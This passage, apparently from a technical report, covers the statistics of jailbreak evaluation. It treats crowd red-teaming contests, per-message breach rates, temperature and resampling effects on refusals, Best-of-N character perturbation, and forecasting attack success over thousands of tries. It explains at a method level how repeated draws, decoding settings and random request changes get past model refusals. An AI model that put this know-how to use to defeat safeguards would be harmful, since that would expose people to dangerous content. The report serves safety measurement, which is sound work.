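| How often does a message from this crowd cause a breach? | Breaches per message | 2.8% |
| How likely is a participant to get any breach at all? | Testers with at least one breach | 26% (1,179 of 4,508) |

A provider that watches for suspicious activity would care most about the rate per message, which is about 35 failed messages for each breach. The rate per tester is more relevant to casual misuse, and it suggests that most people who try will fail. That is only limited reassurance, though, because the 1,179 testers who succeeded averaged 133 breaches each.

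The models' per-message rates range from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Counting each message as an attempt lowers the measured success rate of long attacks. Suppose a tester builds up a story over nine messages and gets a harmful answer on the tenth. By Gray Swan's count, that is one breach in ten attempts, or 10%. By Kaur's definition, which treats a whole adaptive conversation as one trial, it is one breach in one trial, or 100%. A model that produces harmful answers only at the end of long conversations will therefore have a low rate per message even if most of those conversations end in a breach. The Hazard Hunt's 2.8% can't be compared with the injection competition's 3.2% because an attempt in the injection competition was a complete attack, not a single message.

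The choice of attack method can change the ranking of models as well as the size of the figures. Conley and Chang (2026), in *proprietary problems*, a Cisco report, tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, and the two methods ranked the models differently.

### How much 5.7 million messages are worth

Messages from the same tester are more alike than messages from different testers, because each tester has their own level of skill and preferred techniques, and may spend days on the same model. Within a conversation, each message builds on the ones before. A tester who finds a wording that works is likely to send variations of it, so one discovery can produce dozens of breaches.

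The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, corrects for this if each tester's messages count as one cluster. In the Hazard Hunt, the cluster size m averaged 1,264. Gray Swan's totals don't include the correlation ρ, but even a very small value has a large effect. With an assumed ρ of 0.01, the design effect is

1 + (1,264 − 1) × 0.01 ≈ 13.6

and dividing 5.7 million by 13.6 gives about 420,000. On that assumption, the contest was as informative about the overall rate as 420,000 independent messages.

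There is reason to think ρ was higher. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of causing a breach, a tester who sent 1,264 messages would have less than one chance in a trillion of causing none. Yet 74% of testers caused none. Many probably gave up early, since at that rate a tester who sends only 11 messages has about a 74% chance of causing no breach. Others may have kept trying without the skill to succeed.

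To see how much skill alone could matter, suppose all testers sent the same number of messages, the successful 26% shared one breach rate, and the rest had no chance. The successful group's rate would have to be about 10.6%, which makes ρ about 0.08 and the design effect about 102. The contest would then provide only as much information as about 56,000 independent messages. If instead a few testers sent most of the messages, the formula's average m would be too low because it gives too little weight to the largest clusters. The true design effect would then be higher for any given ρ.

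Even 56,000 messages are plenty for estimating one overall rate, since the 95% interval around 2.8% would run from about 2.6% to 2.9%. The correction matters more for finer comparisons, which have fewer attempts. For example, Dziemian and colleagues report a breach rate of 4.82% for agents that use software tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow would require about 90,000 independent attempts. If those attempts were spread evenly across all 464 participants, each would have made about 194, and a ρ of 0.01 would make the interval 1.7 times as wide.

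But no such correction can make the testers representative of real attackers. The interval describes what would happen if Gray Swan repeated the contest with similar people and rules. The rate could be very different for criminals with a specific goal, or for ordinary users who stumble on a harmful answer.

### Prizes, skill and when testers stop

Gray Swan has offered bounties for the first breach as well as leaderboard prizes. It profiles one tester who tied for first place with 924 unique breaches and ranked fourth on speed. Prizes and rankings like these encourage testers to move on to the next goal once they have breached one.

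Stopping at the first breach doesn't inflate the breach rate for a single goal with a constant p. A tester who always continues until the first breach needs 1/p attempts on average, so breaches divided by attempts still comes to p over many campaigns. Stopping does distort the rate when easy and hard goals go into one total. If one goal has a p of 50% and another has a p of 1%, equal numbers of attempts at each would give a combined rate of 25.5%. Testers who stop at the first breach will need about 2 attempts for the easy goal and 100 for the hard one, which makes 2 breaches in 102 attempts, or about 2%. The rate falls, even though the model is the same, because the hard goal now supplies nearly all the attempts.

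Testers who give up on hard goals or reuse a successful attack push the total the other way. In the injection competition, one participant wrote a template that, with minor changes, accounted for 63 successful attacks in the replay set, across 21 goals and nine models. The researchers had removed exact duplicates, but an attack that differs by a single character still counts as new.

Skill can have a similar effect. A contest that attracts beginners will record a lower rate than one restricted to experts, even if the same experts find the same breaches in both. In the injection competition, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The comparison between models is more trustworthy than the absolute rates, because most models faced 130 to 160 attackers and the rate showed no clear relationship with that number. Participants also saw only random aliases for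 the models, which gives some protection against bias in a contest that Anthropic proposed and in which its own model did best.

Organizers can also require attacks to work reliably. In one contest, Gray Swan required an attack to succeed in several test cases, and about 7% of submissions passed. An attack that works half the time would pass three independent tests only one time in eight. So even when few submissions pass under that rule, many of the others may work often enough to be useful to someone who can retry.

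### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker launched on December 1, 2026, with 17 benchmarks. A benchmark avoids some of a contest's problems because Gray Swan decides which attacks each model faces, and no participant can switch to an easier goal. The public competitions supply attacks, and Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run them on new models and keep the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

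Two of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold up against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, using both single messages and longer conversations. Each has results for 54 models, given as the "chance of a break within one attempt", which corresponds to ASR@1. Among the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 1.4% on the chemical benchmark and 2.9% on the biological one. The rates are 2.3% and 3.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

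A single-attempt success rate is a poor guide to how often persistent attackers succeed. Astra's 1.4% on the chemical test could correspond to a success rate of anywhere from 1.4% to 13% within ten independent attempts, depending on how much the success probability p varies between goals. For some tests, Anthropic's system cards also give the chance of success within 15 attempts, which narrows this uncertainty.

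A model's score also depends on which models the attacks first breached. Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had breached Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, where they worked between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had breached Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. A benchmark built mostly from attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model look more secure than it is, while one built from attacks on strong models would make every model look worse. Gray Swan can reduce this problem by adding attacks from each new competition, but a model's score may then change even though the model has not.

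### Mixing weak and strong attacks

Automated red teaming avoids human testers who get bored or chase prizes, but someone still has to choose the attacks. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests. The study first appeared in June, and Franco later added a newer model, Fable 5.1. Franco counted an attempt as a breach if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful.

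Franco used four families of attack. In a tree search, another AI model writes several versions of a request, keeps the most promising and revises them based on the target's answers. Iterative refinement also uses the target's refusals, but revises a prompt step by step. Persuasion makes the request once, in a more sympathetic form. Static attacks disguise the request in fixed ways, such as codes or role-play, and don't adapt to the target's answers.

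| Attack family | Opus 4.8: breaches / attempts | Rate | Fable 5: breaches / attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 / 7,826 | 8.5% | 393 / 7,826 | 5.0% |
| Iterative refinement | 333 / 4,346 | 7.7% | 177 / 3,766 | 4.7% |
| Persuasion | 235 / 7,826 | 3.0% | 33 / 7,826 | 0.4% |
| Static disguises | 80 / 46,956 | 0.2% | 17 / 46,956 | 0.04% |
| All attempts pooled | 1,315 / 66,954 | 2.0% | 620 / 66,374 | 0.9% |

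Franco reports the families separately, and the last row shows why. Pooling them lowers Opus 4.8's rate from 8.5% to 2.0% and Fable 5's from 5.0% to 0.9%, because the static attacks make up 70% of the attempts and almost never work. They are that numerous only because Franco applied six disguises to every request. Adding six more useless disguises would lower the pooled rate further without making either model safer.

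An attacker would choose the method that works, so the share of goals breached by at least one family of attacks is more relevant. The published totals put that share between 8.5% and 16.8% for Opus 4.8, and between 5.0% and 7.9% for Fable 5. For Opus 4.8, the lower limit comes from the tree search alone, and the upper limit assumes that no two breaches involved the same goal. These limits cover only the attacks Franco ran, and iterative refinement never reached some categories of harm.

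Pooling would also distort a comparison with Fable 5.1, which faced only the tree-search and persuasion attacks. Its rate is 8.2%, nearly nine times Fable 5's pooled rate. Fable 5's rate against those same two attack families is 2.7%, so the fair ratio is about three. Even that is uncertain, since Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. The judging rule also matters, because Opus 4.8 would look slightly weaker than Fable 5.1 if one vote out of five were enough for a breach.

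Fable 5's low rate is partly due to how often it returned nothing. It gave a non-empty response to only 56% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, the tree search breached the two models almost equally often, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against this attack comes largely from declining to answer. But an empty response is still a failed attack, so the rate over all attempts is the better measure of protection. The rate over answered attempts becomes important if a developer loosens the filters to reduce false alarms, because more attacks would then get an answer.

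## Sampling temperature and repeated draws: the Llama 2 decoding experiments

An attacker can sometimes get a different result from the same request by changing the settings that control how the model picks words, or by asking again. In 2023, researchers reported that varying these settings broke a version of Llama 2 on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for a well-known automated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues later showed that the two figures measured different things, and reran the experiment to measure how much the settings themselves mattered.

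### How temperature changes the next word

The function that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities is called softmax. For a token i with score z_i, at temperature T, it gives

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request can begin with only one of three words. "Sorry" has a score of 5, "That" has 2 and "Sure" has 0.

| Temperature | "Sorry" | "That" | "Sure" |
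|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 94.7% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes "Sure" about ten times as likely. The ranking of the words never changes, but the gaps between them shrink. If the scores of "Sure" and "Sorry" were swapped, the same change would lower the chance of a compliant opening from 94.7% to 76.6%. A higher temperature can therefore make breaches more likely on goals the model nearly always refuses and less likely on goals it nearly always answers.

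Two other settings shorten the list of candidates before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (here p is a threshold, not the breach probability). At temperature 1, a top-k of 2 would remove "Sure" from the example, and a top-p of 0.9 would leave only "Sorry".

### Temperature 0 on a shared server

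The formula doesn't work at a temperature of 0 because it would divide by zero. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that software usually treats 0 as a special case and always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

Answers can vary widely even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes asking a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

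The cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied they can change which one the model picks, and every later token then depends on that pick.

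The company fixed this with batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. But in a speed test on a smaller model, even an improved version of the fix took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, up from 26. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request requiring repeatable output could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) describes a method that produced repeatable output 15% to 324% faster than batch-invariant routines. Batching isn't the only cause of differing answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines requests sent one at a time, where the answer can still depend on whether the server reuses stored calculations from an earlier request.

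A refusal at temperature 0 is therefore not guaranteed to happen again. But testers learn much less from repeating a request at temperature 0 than from drawing new responses at a higher temperature, because most repeats produce the same sequence of tokens. A thousand refusals of one request at temperature 0 may be closer to one observation than to a thousand, and the rule of three, which assumes independent attempts, would give far too low an upper limit on p.

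### 89% against 31%

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), by Huang, Gupta and colleagues, presented Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the temperature, top-k and top-p. The paper compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes the model more likely to comply. The target was Llama 2 13B Chat, a version trained to refuse harmful requests.

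Chouldechova and colleagues worked out from the description of the experiment how each figure arose. For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 steps of the search on each goal, then drew one response using the final string. For their own attack, they drew 8 responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking of the 392, and a separate judge decided whether that one was a breach. The 31% is therefore an ASR@1, while the 89% is close to an ASR@392. (It is slightly lower than a true ASR@392 would be, because the scoring model sometimes picked the wrong response.)

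With 392 draws, a goal with a p of 1% has a 98% chance of at least one breach, and a p of only 0.56% on every goal would produce the reported 89% success rate. The published figure for GCG is not enough to determine what it would have scored with as many draws. Its rate would have stayed at 31% if its strings worked every time on 31% of goals and never on the rest, but would have reached nearly 100% if they worked 31% of the time on every goal.

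The 89% may still accurately describe the success of one kind of attacker, since anyone who has downloaded Llama 2 can draw 392 responses to a request and keep the best. The mistake was to conclude from the comparison that Generation Exploitation was the more effective attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search produced a breach. That would equalize the number of tries but not the computing time, since GCG also has to find the strings.

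### Comparable estimands and valid measurements

Chouldechova and colleagues use this case to introduce a framework from the social sciences, where researchers often have to measure things they can't observe directly, such as the health of an economy. They start with a threat model that specifies the criterion for harm, the population the tested goals come from, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The threat model and a rule for combining several attempts at one goal together define the estimand.

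They argue that comparing two attack success rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. Conceptual coherence means the estimands are comparable, so that a difference between them would support the claim someone wants to make. Measurement validity means each reported rate measures its estimand. The comparison of 89% with 31% lacks conceptual coherence.

The same problem can be hard to notice when papers use one term for different measures. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one attack works. *GPTFUZZER*, a 2024 paper on automatically generated jailbreaks, uses it for the success rate of the single best attack. If one attack works on half the goals and another works on the other half, the "Top-1" rate is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

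Measurement validity can fail even when the estimands match. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu and colleagues (2024) used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. They concluded that jailbreaks worked especially well on political requests, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy. Answering would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on those requests is therefore weak evidence about safety. Judge errors also reduce validity, particularly when the judge makes more of them on one model than on another.

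### Separating the settings from the number of draws

Huang and colleagues had changed the settings and increased the number of draws at the same time, so their result couldn't show which change had raised the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, using the same 100 harmful requests and 49 settings. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, where the original had stopped at 1.0. They drew 49 responses to each request at each setting, for a total of about 250,000 responses per model.

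On the 13B model, ASR@1 stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. ASR@49 rose with temperature and as top-k and top-p allowed more tokens. Most of the gain that Huang and colleagues had attributed to the settings therefore came from combining varied responses with many draws. The 7B model fits this account less well, because its ASR@1 rose more clearly with temperature.

The average could stay the same because p moved in opposite directions on different goals. At higher temperatures it fell on many goals, while others went from almost zero to a small p. A simplified example with 100 goals shows how much this matters:

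| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| p on 20 goals the model tends to answer | 100% | 80% |
| p on 80 goals it tends to refuse | 0% | 5% |
| ASR@1 | 20% | 20% |
| ASR@10 | 20% | 52% |
| ASR@49 | 20% | 94% |

Lowering p from 100% to 80% on the first group barely hinders a persistent attacker, who will nearly always succeed within two or three tries. Raising p from 0% to 5% on the second group increases that attacker's chance of a breach within 49 tries from zero to 92%. More generally, the function 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply when p is small and then flattens out, so for a given average p, ASR@k is highest when every goal has the same p. A higher temperature makes a model less like the imaginary Model B and more like Model A.

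Results also varied under greedy decoding. A top-k of 1 leaves a single candidate token at each step, so all 49 responses for a goal should have been identical. Some differed by a few words, however, and some goals had success rates strictly between 0% and 100%. The researchers suspect that the variation came from low-precision arithmetic and from splitting the model across several GPUs.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the rerun used the same automated judge as the original, so the 20% is no guide to current models. The arithmetic in the table applies to any model, but temperature's effect on p has to be measured for the goals tested on a newer model.

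### Plain resampling as a baseline

If repeated draws can raise the success rate this much, a jailbreak tested over many tries should have to beat the plain request given the same number of tries. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models, with about 50 tries per goal, but sent each plain request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. Most of the other jailbreaks were below 60%.

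Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and 83% of the requests produced at least one breach. Much of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage over the plain request may therefore have come from having 50 tries instead of one.

The result doesn't prove that resampling is as good as the best jailbreak. The exact 95% interval around 83% of 160 goals runs from about 76% to 89%, which includes the jailbreak's 88%, but the two studies used different judges. Repeated draws also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, about 40% of goals would appear breached within 50 draws even if none were. Text generated at temperature 2.0 is often incoherent, which can make judging harder. Some of the 160 requests were also not harmful.

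Those problems affect the 83% as a measure of danger more than the argument for the baseline, because any jailbreak tested on the same requests with the same judge would face them too. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone introducing a new jailbreak and counting success within k tries show that it clearly beats k plain draws at a high temperature. As a stronger baseline, they suggest Best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes small random changes to the request before each try. Other researchers have since worked out how its success rate grows over thousands of tries.

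### Refusals that change with the seed

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested whether newer models refuse consistently when only the seed and temperature change. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so changing it normally changes the draws. The study first appeared in December 2025, and Larsen revised it in October 2026.

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four openly downloadable models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. A request "flipped" if its five responses at one temperature did not all receive the same label.

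| Model | Flip rate at temperature 0 | Flip rate at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Mean | 7.8% | 19.4% |

A flip can be a change from refusal to partial help, so not every flip is a breach. When Larsen pooled all 20 responses to each request, 24.9% of requests flipped on average. Counting partial help as a refusal reduced that to 11.4%. The share of responses labeled as compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, possibly because more of the text was incoherent. As with Llama 2 13B, a higher temperature made the answers more variable without making any given answer more likely to be harmful.

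The judge, Claude, caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. At that temperature, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but Claude gave mixed labels to the responses for 9 of these requests. Claude was running at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed.

Stability also depended on the kind of request. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of 112 requests involving copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with none of 15 about self-harm. Much of the instability may therefore come from requests where it is unclear what the model should do. Results could differ for larger models or for requests disguised by jailbreaks.

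Larsen recommends one sample per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, with ten when pooling results across temperatures. Larsen based this advice on how well a few responses from Llama 3.1 8B predicted the most common label in the full set. At temperature 1.0, one response matched the most common label of five 90.3% of the time, and three matched it 94.8% of the time. Five matched by definition because they were the full set.

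That is reasonable advice for finding out what a model usually does, but a red team often wants to know whether a persistent attacker will succeed, which is a different quantity. If a model refuses a request three times out of five, the most common label is "refusal", yet an attacker would need only 2.5 tries on average to get an answer. Three refusals in a row are compatible with a p as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Testers need 59 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach on a goal with a p of 5%.

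Larsen also estimates how many tries an attacker would need, and finds a median of two. That median covers only the 454 combinations of model and request, 13% of the 3,504 tested, in which the model complied at least once in 20 responses. It leaves out the other 87%, which are censored results.

### Which temperature to report

The main figure should come from the settings that users will get. A developer who tests a chatbot at temperature 0 and releases it at 1.0 may miss every goal on which the model refuses 95% of the time. Greedy decoding is still useful when runs need to be repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal recommend repeatable runs for finding what caused a change in behavior, and multiple runs under realistic conditions for measuring how a system behaves in use.

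If attackers can choose the decoding settings, as they can with any model they download, testers should also report the worst setting they found. Which setting is worst depends on the number of attempts. On Llama 2 13B, most settings produced about the same attack success rate for a single attempt, but the higher temperatures produced clearly higher rates over 49 attempts. A report should therefore give the temperature, top-k, top-p and number of attempts (k) alongside the success rate.

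Picking the worst of many settings also biases the result upward. Suppose p is 20% for every goal at all 51 settings, and testers try each of 100 goals once per setting. Chance alone will push the highest of the 51 rates to around 29%. Testers can avoid this bias by using half the goals to choose the worst setting and the other half to measure it.

Many of the newest commercial models don't let users choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, current in November 2026, tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values cause an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says that the model has the same temperature restriction as Fable 5, and that users must leave top-p at 0.99 or unset and can't use top-k. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* notes that the available settings differ between models, particularly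 for newer reasoning models. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that a model accepts only the default temperature of 1.

When the provider fixes the temperature, testers and attackers face the same setting, so testers don't need to look for a worst-case temperature. Repeated draws still matter because the responses vary. Users may also have other controls that affect the result. Fable 5.2, for example, has five effort levels, which determine how deeply the model thinks before answering. Testers should report the level they used, and test the others if attackers can select them.

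Testers can also mislabel results when a provider fixes the sampling settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature that OpenRouter customers specify. A tester who requests temperature 0 would get normal answers and might publish them as greedy results. One check is to send the same harmless request a few dozen times. If the answers differ within the first few words, the software is probably still sampling, although a reasoning model's hidden thinking could have diverged before the visible answer began. If testers can't confirm the temperature, they should report the results as "provider default".

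## Predicting success over thousands of tries: Best-of-N jailbreaking

Best-of-N jailbreaking makes small random changes to each request and can take thousands of tries per goal. Running that many is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from a hundred tries or fewer. This is difficult because success over thousands of tries depends on the goals with the smallest p, and a short test provides little information about those.

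### Ten thousand tries per request

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested the method on leading models that have all since been superseded. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. For each try, a program randomly altered the request's characters while keeping it readable, sent it to the model at temperature 1 and passed the response to an automated judge. The program stopped at the first breach or after 10,000 tries. The researchers read every response the judge had flagged and rejected the false alarms. They counted a response as a breach if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

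Within 10,000 tries, the program achieved 89% of the goals on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sending each request once, without changes, achieved 0.6% of the goals on Claude and none on Gemini.

Over 500 tries, the random changes raised the success rate for text to between 3.5 and 22 times that of resampling with unaltered requests. They also supplied much of the variation between tries, since lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the success rate by as little as 0.7 percentage points on one model, although it fell by 27.7 on another. But few altered prompts worked reliably. When the researchers sent each successful text prompt another 100 times at temperature 1, only about 30% of the responses were harmful. In this kind of test, p for a goal is therefore an average over many wordings, and an attacker who finds a good wording can reuse it with a much higher p.

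Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate followed a power law, a curve in which one quantity changes as a fixed power of another:

−log(ASR@k) ≈ c × k^(−a)

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" fits the constants c and a separately for each model. When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR@k) is nearly equal to the share of goals not yet breached, so each tenfold increase in tries divides that share by about 10^a. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reported rates, 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000, give an a of about 0.28. A power law through those two points gives 62% at 1,000 tries and would reach 88% at 100,000.

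This is slow growth. If every goal had the same p, a success rate of 41% after 100 tries would mean 99.5% after 1,000.

The researchers also used the power law to predict the success rate after 10,000 tries on text from the results of the first 1,000. The predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average and were consistently too low for models whose final rate was high.

### Why a power law appears

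The power law is puzzling because no single goal follows one. If each try at a goal has the same probability p of success, the chance that k independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this pattern for individual goals in the data from Hughes and colleagues, then showed how a power law can emerge from the sum of many exponential curves.

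A hypothetical set of goals illustrates the mechanism. Half have a p of 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on.

| Tries per goal | Goals still unbreached | ASR@k |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 35% |
| 100 | 33% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 92% |

Each tenfold increase in tries breaches roughly one more group and halves the unbreached share. That share therefore follows a power law with an a of 0.30, even though the unbreached part of each group shrinks exponentially.

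Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of goals, meaning how thickly they are spread over the possible values of p, is close to C × p^(a−1) for some constant C. Then for large k, −log(ASR@k) is close to C × Γ(a) × k^(−a), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a lasting power law implies this distribution of p near zero. The distribution near zero matters because after k tries, most of the unbreached goals have a p below about 1/k. The success rate at 10,000 tries therefore largely measures how many goals have a p below one in 10,000.

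This explains an exception in the original experiment, where the success rate on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every goal within the permitted number of tries, so there were no very hard goals to slow the rise.

It also means that a is partly a property of the list of goals. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws appear in benchmarks because benchmark designers deliberately include tasks of widely varying difficulty. A developer who added fifty very hard goals to the list would flatten the curve without changing the model.

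### Estimating ASR@k from stored attempts

When testers have already made at least k tries at each goal, they don't need to assume any curve. They can use the estimator from *Cortex*, which for a goal with s breaches in M stored tries is

1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k)

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from M. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no breach. With 3 breaches in 100 tries and a k of 10, it is

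(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.73

so the estimate is 27%. Averaging over the goals gives ASR@10. Putting the observed 3% into the independence formula would give 26%, which is slightly too low on average because that formula flattens out as p rises.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this estimator in *Depth, Not Breadth* and explain when it can mislead. The calculation is always correct for the stored tries, but it describes an attacker's chances only if those tries were really different. In an early version of their experiment, one attack sent an identical prompt every time to a model running at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so its hundred responses to each goal were effectively one attempt repeated. The researchers raised the temperature to 1 and reran everything.

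They recommend counting the distinct responses to each goal and dividing by the number of tries. In their corrected experiments, the typical result was between 0.97 and 1. A low figure is worth investigating, but it doesn't always indicate a mistake, since a filter that blocks every try with the same message also produces identical responses.

The estimator also requires testers to continue after the first breach, which Hughes and colleagues did not do. To estimate success rates for smaller numbers of tries, they reshuffled each goal's record. If the first breach came on try T, reshuffling moves it to first place with probability 1/T. For a goal with a p of 1%, the average of 1/T is about 4.7%, because a few early breaches raise it. The early part of their curves, including Claude's 41% after 100 tries, is therefore probably too high, but the rate at 10,000 tries is unaffected. A curve that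 starts too high also rises too slowly, which may be one reason their forecasts were too low.

### SABER: forecasting from a hundred tries

The estimator can't predict ASR for more tries than were stored. To predict ASR@1000 from 100 tries per goal, testers have to assume something about the goals they haven't breached yet. In their method, SABER, Feng and colleagues assume that p varies across goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.

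A Beta distribution has two parameters, a and b, and its density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). The average p is a/(a + b), and a small a means that many goals have a p close to zero. As tries accumulate, the easy goals fall and the hard ones remain, so the average p among the unbreached goals declines. After j failed tries it is a/(a + b + j). Multiplying the chances of surviving each successive try gives the share of goals still unbreached after k tries, and for large k the result is close to a simple formula:

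ASR@k ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × k^(−a)

When the success rate is high, this is the power law that Hughes and colleagues had found by fitting curves, with the same exponent a.

With a = 0.4 and b = 4, the average p is 0.4/4.4, so ASR@1 is 9%. The ratio Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69, and 100^(−0.4) is about 0.158, which gives an ASR@100 of about 73%. The same calculation gives an ASR@1000 of about 89%. If all the goals shared a p of 9%, the attacker would breach almost 100% of them within 100 tries. The difference comes from the hard goals, since about 12% of the goals in this Beta distribution have a p below 0.1%.

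The formula is less accurate for small k. At 10 tries, it gives 33%, but the exact figure is 41%. Feng and colleagues correct this by replacing k with k + b + (a − 1)/2.

To use SABER, testers make n tries at every goal, count the breaches and find the a and b that make those counts most likely. They can then start from the success rate they measured and use the model only for the growth beyond it:

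ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^a

With a measured rate of 73% after 100 tries and a = 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 89%. If the true a were 0.3 or 0.5, the forecast would be 86% or 91%, so a moderate error in a has little effect over one tenfold step, but the effect grows with every further step.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the 159 HarmBench goals, using three attacks, two models and two automated judges. From 100 tries per goal, it predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which put each goal's observed breach rate into the independence formula, was off by an average of 12.04 points. That method treats any goal with no breach in 100 tries as unbreachable. But if a goal has a p of 0.5%, there is about a 61% chance that 100 tries will all fail to breach it, while 1,000 tries will almost certainly succeed at least once.

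Individual errors varied around the average of 1.66. In the worst case, SABER predicted 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%, while some other combinations were so close to 100% that any reasonable method would have predicted them well. SABER can also estimate how many tries an attacker would need to reach a given success rate. In one case, using data from 200 tries per goal, it predicted that reaching 95% of the goals would take 466 tries, and the actual number was 484.

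The number of goals matters as well as the number of tries. In a simulation with the same a of 0.4 and b of 4, Feng and colleagues found that 50 tries at each of 159 goals estimated a and b almost as accurately as 1,000 tries. Adding goals continued to help after that point. A team with a fixed budget may therefore learn more by adding goals than by making more tries at each one.

Differences in a can also change which of two attacks does better as the number of tries grows. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random character changes had a lower ASR@1 than ADV-LLM, in which a trained model writes additions to the request. By 15 tries the random changes were ahead, and by 1,000 they had breached 93% of the goals to ADV-LLM's 75%, according to one of the judges. A team that compared the two attacks only on single attempts would choose ADV-LLM, even though it breaches fewer goals over many tries.

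### Where the curve bends

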